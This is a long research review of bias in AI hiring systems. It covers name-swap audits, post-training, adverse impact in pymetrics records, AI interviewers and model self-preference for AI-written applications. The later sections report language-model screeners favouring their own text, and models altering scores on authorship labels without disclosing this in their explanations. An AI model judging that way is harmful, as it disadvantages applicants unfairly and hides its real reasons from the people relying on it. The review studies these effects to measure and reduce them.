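The larger audit is better evidence that several models have a small bias towards Black names, and the smaller one is better evidence that newer models show no large bias when rating or ranking job applicants. Both used very short prompts and, where possible, turned off the models' reasoning. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names shrank almost to zero, but two models are too few to establish whether reasoning generally has this effect.

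### Where does the lean come from?

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A popular explanation for the lean is that this second stage, called post-training, overcorrects the prejudice in the original text.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. They gave each model pairs of résumés for 177 occupations and made it choose one from each pair. They stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status outright instead of hinting at identity with names. Across all 20 post-trained models, women were 13% more likely than men to win a comparison and Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones, while disabled candidates were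 6% less likely. A 13% advantage means that a woman wins about 53 times in 100 against an otherwise equal man.

Post-training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, but this is weaker evidence of overcorrection than its size suggests. The base models barely responded to anything, including qualifications, and post-training also multiplied the weight they gave to education, experience and skills by between 3.4 and 4.5. Much of the increase may therefore reflect models becoming more responsive to résumés in general, with a smaller part specific to race and sex. Overcorrection also doesn't explain why the penalty for disability grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that post-training data contain less material about the equal treatment of disabled people, and they found this in the one model family whose data they could inspect.

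The effect of post-training on racial bias is much less clear when names, rather than explicit labels, indicate race. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models by having them choose between two candidates for an interview. Most models leaned towards Black, female and younger candidates. Post-training moved the average slightly further towards Black candidates, but nearly all of that shift came from two models, where it mainly removed a bias of about 7 points against Black candidates.

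An audit that tested only race and sex would have missed the most consistent bias the study found, which was against older candidates. Every post-trained model favoured candidates under 35 over those above 45, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. In eight of the ten models, post-training had made older candidates less likely to win.

Bone and colleagues also measured how often the models rejected the same people. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%, mostly because the models came to agree about qualifications. Among older candidates, 20.1% were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. A rejected applicant gains less by trying elsewhere if the next employer's screener runs on a similar model.

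### Higher salaries for men

A model that recommends women for interviews may still estimate lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then in that of a senior expert with fairness training. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, even in the role with fairness training. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% across the ten combinations of model and role.

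But the male and female versions differed in more than names, titles and pronouns. To imitate how people often describe men and women, the researchers used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. One candidate appeared as both Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical lead", and Mrs. Emily Walker, a "people manager". An employer might reasonably pay different salaries for those two roles.

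A follow-up with 300 résumés also paired male-coded words with female names and female-coded words with male names, to separate the effect of the words from that of the name. The male-coded words raised the estimated salary in all four models tested, whether the models acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. A male name, title and pronoun raised it significantly in three of the four models in the recruiter role, by about 1.2% to 1.5%, but in only one in the expert role. Where the effect of the name, title and pronoun was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the total gap.

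GPT-4o-mini was tested in both this study and the yes-or-no audit, where Gao and colleagues found that it called back women 1.85 points more often than men. In the main salary study, its estimates were $899 higher for men when it acted as an ordinary recruiter. With the descriptive words held fixed, the male identity lowered its estimate by $329, but this difference was not statistically significant. The model's apparent preference for men therefore seems to come from the words in the résumé. Real men and women may describe themselves differently, so a screener that rewards the typically male style could cause disparate impact that an audit swapping only names would not detect.

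Differences by race varied from model to model. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. The versions of the applicant for each racial group also mentioned different affiliations, and sometimes a language, so the significant differences may not come from race itself. The five models are mostly old or small, so the salary results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

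### Stereotypes about invented groups

All these audits test for biases a model already has. A screener that learns which of its hires did well could also develop new ones. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. Gizmodo covered the study in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026).

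The player acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city and fills 40 jobs, one at a time. Each job has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point for each success. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. The jobs fall into four classes, with typical jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor.

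Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in its own kind of work. If p is the share of a group's hires in each class of job, the stratification index is

SI = 2 − average over groups of [−Σ p × log₂(p)]

The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly across the four classes and 2 if each group works in only one. Random choices produce an index of 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs. Human players scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, about what a group would score with 85% of its hires in one class and 15% in another, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models scored higher.

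When a model hires a Tufa doctor who succeeds, it sends the next Tufa to a similar job. It seldom tries anyone else, so it never learns that a Weki would have done equally well.

Every choice in the game succeeds nine times in ten, so a model that always hires Tufa doctors earns as many points on average as one that varies its choices, but it harms any Weki who wanted to be a doctor. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, so that early choices usually failed, the models stratified less, but most still did so more than random choice would. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education also reduced stratification. A real screener sees a full résumé, so the effect may well be weaker in practice. Nobody has yet shown it in a deployed system.

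Instructions to be fair helped only somewhat, while a bonus for variety worked much better. The bonus shrank each time the player hired someone from the same group for the same class of job. It brought almost every model except Gemini below the index for random choices.

This bias is hard to audit because the favoured group changes from one run to the next. A name-swap test that starts a fresh session for every application would find no bias. Testing a hundred separate agents with long histories might not reveal it either, because their biases could cancel out in the average. An auditor would need to copy a single agent together with its memory and give matched applicants to different copies. An agent that repeatedly hires freelancers and sees how their work turns out is in much the same position as the player in the game.

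### From a bare model to a hiring product

An employer's instructions to a model usually describe the company and say how selective to be, and these details can change the result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and limits such as "only accept candidates in the top 10%". Models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet then showed differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions against bias had worked in artificial tests but failed in these more realistic ones.

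The added context must have changed how the models judged the applicants, because a stricter cutoff alone would not create such a gap. If a name always raised an applicant's score by the same small amount, the gap in percentage points would be largest when about half of applicants pass, and would shrink as the employer became more selective. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias to below 2.5% by finding the internal signals that represent race and sex and neutralising them, but an employer who rents a model from another company normally can't access those signals.

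Many products screen applicants without asking a language model a yes-or-no question. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative, in which software converts each résumé and the job description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks candidates by how closely their résumés' lists match the job description's. This method doesn't ask a model to play a recruiter, and post-training of the kind that Wang and colleagues studied may matter little.

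Most of the authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They tried their audit on 100 invented candidates with signals of sex, age, place of residence, language and disability, but not race. Candidates' scores and their chances of staying on the shortlist remained within the limits the authors had set. Some measures of the ranking produced borderline warnings, including one for the neutral résumés, which carried no such signals. That warning can't be evidence of discrimination, and it shows why an audit of a product needs a neutral comparison.

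Products also combine parts from several suppliers. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists tools that find candidates, extract details from résumés, match people to jobs, predict personality and analyse video interviews. If the software that extracts details misreads one group's job titles, an unbiased model later in the process will still rank that group lower.

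A gap in a bare model is therefore a good reason to test the products built on it, but those products may not share the gap, or may favour a different group. Finding no gap in the bare model is even less reassuring, because adding a few lines about the employer can produce a bias that a simpler prompt didn't reveal. Sending matched applications through the finished product, with the employer's own instructions, cutoff and order of candidates, is more informative. Even this test measures only the tool's behaviour, which *Applied and Filtered* (2026) distinguishes from the outcome of the hiring process around it. For example, a recruiter may look only at the first ten names on the software's list.

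## What do records of real hiring decisions add?

The audits so far tested screeners with invented applicants. Records of real decisions show whom a screener has turned down, and researchers can use them to follow one person from employer to employer. A few companies have also let researchers randomly assign real applicants to different hiring methods, which shows what changes when an employer switches to AI.

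### One vendor, 156 employers

The largest set of records comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for big employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company shared the data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

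Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, it recommends 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers are unlikely to consider the rest, because a typical position attracts thousands of applications.

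The model receives data on how a person played the games but not the person's name, so an auditor who swapped names would find no effect. The model could still have a disparate impact by race if groups play the games differently, or if the client's current employees play in a way that is more common in one group.

### Why a pooled ratio can hide a disparity

The usual measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the most selected group. The impact ratio is

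52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90

The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were 0.91 and 0.97, so every group passes. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier study, also with pooled data.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. In 136 (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, like the one Kline and colleagues used, 82 positions (10.6%) remained. At most about four of these should be false alarms. The same procedure flagged 5.3% of positions for adverse impact on Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

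Two invented positions show how a pooled ratio of 0.90 can arise:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| B | 650 of 1,000 | 566 of 1,000 | 0.87 |
| Both together | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 1,166 of 2,000 (58.3%) | 0.90 |

Position A fails the test badly for Black applicants, but position B favors them enough to bring the combined ratio above 0.8. Black applicants for position A are still at a disadvantage.

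Pooling can also mislead when every position disadvantages the same group. Suppose a strict model for one position recommends 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants, and a lenient model for another recommends 80% and 60%. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both positions. If four-fifths of white applicants choose the strict position and four-fifths of Black applicants choose the lenient one, the pooled rates are 48% for white applicants and 54% for Black applicants, which seem to favour Black applicants.

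Vendors still publish pooled figures. Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, a page on the website of another hiring-software company, reports an impact ratio of 0.962 for men across 23.8 million assessments, after excluding about 75 million other records. A pooled figure can't rule out a large disparity in particular jobs. Some legally required bias audits may have the same weakness, because New York City's official worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

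### How large is the disparity?

The 82 flagged positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 26% of all the applications Black people submitted, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the most selected group's rate, another 11,513 of those applications would have passed. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points at these positions. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the test picks out positions where the gap looks largest. The 29-point gap also isn't comparable with the gaps of two or three points from résumé audits, because it includes any real differences in how people played.

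The test can miss serious disparities in positions with few applicants. With 30 Black and 300 white applicants and a white selection rate of 58%, the gap in selection rates has to reach about 19 percentage points to be significant, an impact ratio of about 0.68. A ratio of 0.75 would pass the test even though it is below the legal threshold.

Race is also missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people. The count is too low if any untested position has adverse impact, but the share of positions with it could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because employers who allow the question may differ from those who don't.

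The data don't quite support the claim by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), in its summary *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, that the average "hides the real discrimination happening job by job." Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer may be able to defend a test that predicts good work. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well people would have done the jobs, and they could not determine whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

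The study is also weak evidence about today's AI agents. Its models scored games rather than reading applications, and its data end in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. But the point about pooling holds for any screener because it is arithmetic.

### When people and software share the decision

Pooled figures hid disparities in Barcelona too. *Applied and Filtered* audits about 497,000 records from the city's employment agency between 2017 and 2022. Agency staff search a commercial platform with filters and keywords, then choose a shortlist by hand. Men and women did about equally well overall, but women's impact ratio was 0.786 for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs and 0.77 among people aged 46 to 55.

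The records contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Thousands of separate choices over five years would be unlikely to leave out the whole group, so a filter, an eligibility rule or a quirk of record-keeping seems more likely. It is hard to tell which, because the agency kept no log of its staff's search terms or of the profiles the platform left out.

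The records also lack candidates' qualifications and the employers' later decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, therefore concludes that the audit can't establish what caused the disparities. Women in mid-salary jobs may have lost out because of the platform, the staff or a difference in experience.

Outsiders can sometimes gather evidence from a live system without the operator's records. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* examined the rankings that LinkedIn gives recruiters and found that minority groups were under-represented near the top in many searches. It also found that the stability of candidates' rankings from day to day differed between demographic groups. A candidate who drops out of the results after a day is less likely to hear from a recruiter, and a single snapshot of the rankings would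 miss that change.

### Rejected by every employer

The pymetrics data also show what happens to people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when every position a person applies to turns them down. Some people will be that unlucky even if employers decide independently, so the auditor needs a baseline. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the expected rate of systemic rejection among people who apply to k positions is

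average over applicants of (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where each applicant's product covers the positions that person chose. If every position recommended half its applicants, about 6% of people who applied to four positions would fail at all of them, and about 0.1% of people who applied to ten. In the real data, the models rejected 10% of the first group everywhere and 4% of the second. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the baseline from each position's actual selection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications.

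The 4% figure is based on only the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people. Of all applicants, 84% applied to just one position. The excess is much better established among the hundreds of thousands who applied to two, three or four.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stores applicants' game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, so someone who plays badly because of a headache carries those results into applications to other employers that use pymetrics. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so an applicant to both would get the same score.

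It is less clear how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor. Real applicants differ in ability, and recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. To support their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to Kline and colleagues' résumé experiment, where many different companies made the decisions, and found that systemic rejection closely matched it. But Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had few weak candidates to agree on. The comparison therefore can't show how often separate employers would reject the same real people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on applicants' quality and that this affects their result on systemic rejection.

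They also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. A pymetrics model always gives the same output for the same gameplay, so the company could run old applicants' gameplay through models they had never faced. It tested a random sample of 1,000 people on 495 models and got usable results for 939 people. Nobody failed with every model, and even the least successful person got recommendations from 52.

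No one applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had really assessed that person. This still raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. When they drew positions at random from these sets, a person had to apply to 25 to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A recommendation only sends an applicant on to a human recruiter, so getting an interview would take even more applications.

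### Assigning applicants to an AI interviewer

Records can't show what would have happened if an employer had not used AI. To find out, researchers have to assign real applicants at random. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) did this in *Voice AI in Firms* with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer-service workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned the eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter by phone or in person (13,557), a phone interview with an AI voice agent (40,103), or a choice between the two (13,396).

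The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
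| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Chance alone would very rarely produce differences this large. Leniency towards the AI's candidates also seems unlikely to explain them, because lower standards would normally lead to worse hires. Among people who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still in the job after a month, compared with 57% of the human group. The AI's interviews covered more of the required topics, which may have given recruiters better information. Recruiters also gave the interview less weight when the AI had conducted it, and relied more on the language test.

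The experiment measures the combined effect of everything that changed when AI replaced human interviewers, not just the conversation. Recruiters judged the human group from interviews they had conducted themselves, but judged the AI group from recordings and transcripts. The AI could also call applicants sooner, which matters when candidates apply to several recruiters at once. About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, and 7% had technical failures.

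Among survey respondents, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their sex, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 84 people reported this, and feeling discriminated against isn't the same as losing an offer. A direct test would measure whether the gap in offer rates between men and women changed when the AI took over. Given the number of applicants, about 60% of whom were women, the experiment could reliably detect a change in that gap only if it was about 1.7 percentage points or more. That is large next to an offer rate of around 9%, so an experiment big enough to evaluate a tool can easily be too small to evaluate its fairness.

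The revised version, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the results come from one recruitment company and mostly cover entry-level service jobs. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. After the study ended, he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

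### Applicants who drop out

*Better Together* (2025) describes another experiment, in which researchers advertised four technical jobs on LinkedIn and randomly decided whether the recruiter drawing up a shortlist saw a report on each candidate's AI interview. The hiring managers who met the shortlisted candidates didn't know which group each one came from. This design isolates the value of the report, but only among people willing to sit the interview, which 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed.

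In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different interview formats to measure how many would drop out. Compared with no interview, asking for recorded answers with no interviewer present cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, and a live online interview cut it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded format.

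A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the same interviews. The tool gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 points higher. An employer that adopted both the recorded interviews and the AI scoring might therefore lose more women at the interview stage, then favour those who remained at the scoring stage. An impact ratio calculated from completed interviews would reflect only the second effect.

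### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched fictitious applications, as in Kline and colleagues | A trait such as a name changed the decision | How many real people lose out, and whether the same people lose repeatedly |
| Records of real applicants, as in Bommasani and colleagues | Selection rates differ between groups, in which jobs and by how much | Why they differ, unless the records include qualifications |
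| Random assignment of real applicants, as in Jabarian and Henkel | Switching to AI changed offers or retention | Whether the old or the new process was fair, and whether other employers would get the same result |

Two accurate audits of the same screener can reach opposite conclusions. The pymetrics models would have passed any test with swapped names, yet they had adverse impact at dozens of positions. A screener can also discriminate by name without having adverse impact. Suppose that 60% of the women who apply for a job are qualified, but only 50% of the men are. If the screener passes every qualified man but rejects one in six qualified women because of their names, it passes 50% of each group, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. Only matched applications, or records with good data on qualifications, would uncover the discrimination.

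## Do hiring systems and clients favour AI-made applications or human ones?

An auditor can vary whether a person or an AI wrote an application as easily as the name on it. In laboratory tests, AI models strongly prefer summaries and product descriptions written by AI. People tend to pay less for work once they know that AI helped with it. These findings can both be true because the first experiments vary who wrote the text, while the second vary whether people know that AI was involved.

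If the tree-care company compares a proposal that an animator wrote with one that a chatbot wrote for her, without knowing which is which, its choice reflects the text. If it reads the same proposal with or without a note that AI helped write it, any difference in its reaction comes from the note. If it chooses between the animator and an AI agent that would make the advertisement itself, its choice also reflects whether it wants a person or an AI to do the work. The same client could like a chatbot's prose, think less of an animator who admits to using it, and refuse to hire an agent however little it charged.

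### Screeners that prefer their own writing

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text by people or other models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were in wide use. They removed the short summary from each résumé, gave a model the rest, and asked it for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Acting as a screener, the same model then compared only the two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

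Xu and colleagues define the bias as the share of pairs in which the model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. A bias of 82% means the model chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Eight of the nine models had a bias between 26% and 98%.

The new summaries might simply have been better, so the researchers also estimated what each model would do if the two summaries were equally good. Let P be the probability that a model picks its own summary. Their regression amounts to

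ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = β + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

where each d is the difference between the two summaries in some measured feature, such as length, tone, use of pronouns or similarity to the rest of the résumé. When the summaries match on every feature, only β remains. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives P = 0.91 and a bias of 82%. Six of the nine models had an adjusted bias of 67% to 82%. The three smallest had much less, and one of them had none.

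### Does the control for quality work?

The control works only partly, because the new summaries often contained more information. One applicant's own summary mentioned a "friendly and outgoing attitude" and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's version added a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and recognition for customer satisfaction, all taken from the rest of the résumé, which the screener could not see. A recruiter who had only the two summaries would also have good reason to choose GPT-4o's. One of the measured features, similarity to the résumé, captures some of the added detail, but none of them measures whether a qualification matters to an employer.

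The regression also has little variation to fit when a model nearly always makes the same choice. A model with an unadjusted bias of 98% picked the human summary in only about 22 of the 2,245 pairs, so its adjusted figure depends heavily on the assumed form of the equation.

As a second check, Xu and colleagues hired 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human ones. But each annotator judged only 30 pairs, so the estimates can be very imprecise. In one comparison between two AI models, the 95% interval ran from −22% to 47%.

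In a better test, the models were asked to polish the human summaries without adding or removing facts. The adjusted bias then fell for all the large models, most for GPT-4o. The table's figures for polished summaries are calculated from the published regression coefficients, and its last two columns show how two remedies changed the bias for newly written summaries.

| Screener | Newly written summary | Polished human summary | New summary, screener told to ignore the source | New summary, three models vote |
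|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 49% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79% | 69% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 64% | 60% | 29% |

The figures for polished summaries are better estimates of self-preference and are still very large. They may also be too high, because polishing corrects clumsy sentences that a human recruiter would notice too.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. The screener received summaries of five candidates, each in a human and an AI version, and chose four of the ten. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. It isn't clear whether these percentages are ratios or differences in shares of the shortlist. At 60%, AI versions would take about 2.5 of the four places if it is a ratio and 3.2 if it is a difference. The simulation used the screener's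 newly written summaries, so the AI versions' advantage also reflects the extra information in them.

### Two remedies

The simpler remedy is to tell the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a résumé and to judge only the quality of the content. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the bias fell by 62% for Llama but by only 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek.

The other remedy added two small Llama models to the screener and let the three vote, which cut the bias by 60% to 71%. But the small models chose between human and AI summaries almost at random. Two voters choosing at random agree half the time, and the large model decides the result only when they disagree. That alone would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, so chance could explain most of the improvement. If the small models are equally poor at recognising good applicants, the panel also loses much of the large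 model's ability to do so. Xu and colleagues report the fall in bias but not whether the panel still picked the better candidates.

### Do models prefer their own text or any AI text?

A model that prefers its own writing to human writing may favour AI writing in general. Xu and colleagues found mixed results when they compared AI summaries with each other. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama's. GPT-4o, however, preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own.

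In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer AI-written text outside hiring. Five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. The product test controlled for content better than Xu and colleagues' main experiment, because the models wrote their descriptions from a list of features extracted from the human version. Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, and counted as bias only the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeded people's.

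| Descriptions by GPT-4 | AI models chose the AI version | People chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The product gap is too large to dismiss easily, but the human figures come from only 13 research assistants. A critic suggested that AI text might just communicate well. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model is wrong to treat the style of a description as evidence about the product, whether or not AI text communicates well. The same applies to hiring, since an animator's cover letter is weak evidence of how well she animates.

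The five models had written descriptions as well as judging them, so Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, could use the same data to test for true self-preference. Suppose sᵢⱼ is how often model j chooses text by model i over human text. Żatuchin fitted

sᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (if i = j)

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the general appeal of model i's writing, and bⱼ is model j's general preference for AI text. γ applies only when a model judges its own work. Across the three datasets, γ was 1.9 percentage points. To test whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning which judge counted as each writer's "own", and 17 gave a value at least as large. The data rule out self-preference of more than about 4 points, while the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Żatuchin runs a company with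 a commercial interest in whether models have the same preferences, but the counts behind the analysis are public.

If models favour AI-written text in general, applicants benefit from using almost any capable chatbot, without having to guess which one the employer uses. People who write their own applications are at a disadvantage whether models favour all AI-written text or only their own.

### Newer models

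The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When screeners saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. Once they also saw the CV, that advantage shrank to 0.12 points. With the CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. On CVs alone, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones. Giving a screener the full record may therefore be a better remedy than adding voters who choose at random.

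Small differences still matter near a cutoff. In the worst pairing, the well-matched candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop, while the weaker candidates used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of 25 well-matched candidates lost their places because of the difference in models, on top of roughly two who would have lost them through random variation in scores. Screeners mainly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement. After Pagan and colleagues accounted for this and other measurable features of style, the choice of model explained almost no further variation in scores.

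AI wrote all the letters, so the experiment can't show whether newer screeners still prefer AI text to human text. Nobody seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison with human text on the leading models of late 2026. Their large percentages are good evidence about 2024 models reading isolated summaries, but not about current screeners that read whole applications.

### AI-written applications in real hiring

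The best evidence from a real market comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace like Upwork, where people made the hiring decisions. In April 2023, it introduced a tool that wrote cover letters for freelancers to use or edit. Employers couldn't see who had the tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) estimates that access raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, about 5% of the baseline rate of 7.37%. Some freelancers with access didn't use the tool, so the effect of sending an AI-written letter may be larger. Cui, Dias and Ye consider the callback result suggestive rather than robust.

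Recruiters also seem to notice that polished writing is weak evidence of an applicant's ability. In an experiment with recruiters from firms including Philips and PwC, cover letters written with ChatGPT's help got higher scores but no more interview invitations, according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances*. The tool helped weaker applicants most, which made applicants harder to tell apart. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com data in which Galdin and Silbert found that employers hire high-ability workers 19% less often once AI makes written applications uninformative. So applicants who write well without AI can be hired less often even if nobody prefers AI text.

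### When the reader knows about the AI

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently chose to pay workers less when they knew the workers had used AI. The penalty also appeared when participants decided real payments to gig workers. It held whatever participants thought of the quality of the work, so perceived quality alone doesn't explain it. PsyPost describes four further experiments, with more than 4,400 people, on the social penalty for using AI at work.

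*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment with 450 workers hired on Upwork to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers knew that feedback from a human-resources specialist would guide who got a second, better-paid job. The experiment varied what the specialist could see. In one version, the specialist saw only the workers' accuracy, not how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. This design can test whether workers rely on AI less when an evaluator can see how much they use it, but not how ordinary clients treat AI use, because the employer was a researcher.

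AI judges respond to labels too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing between human and AI literary passages picked the AI passage 49.7% of the time without labels, 39.6% with correct labels and 62.7% with the labels swapped. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that many models raise a score when told that the work is their own and lower it when told that it is another's, whoever produced it. Neither experiment involved job applications, but a screener could plausibly prefer AI prose and still penalise an applicant who admits to using it. The screener's stated reasons might not reveal the penalty. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a study in which labels changed models' choices without appearing in their explanations.

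To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label, an experimenter has to vary both. Suppose recruiters give these average ratings out of ten, in an invented example:

| | Recruiter believes a person wrote it | Recruiter believes AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| AI wrote it | 6.6 | 6.0 |

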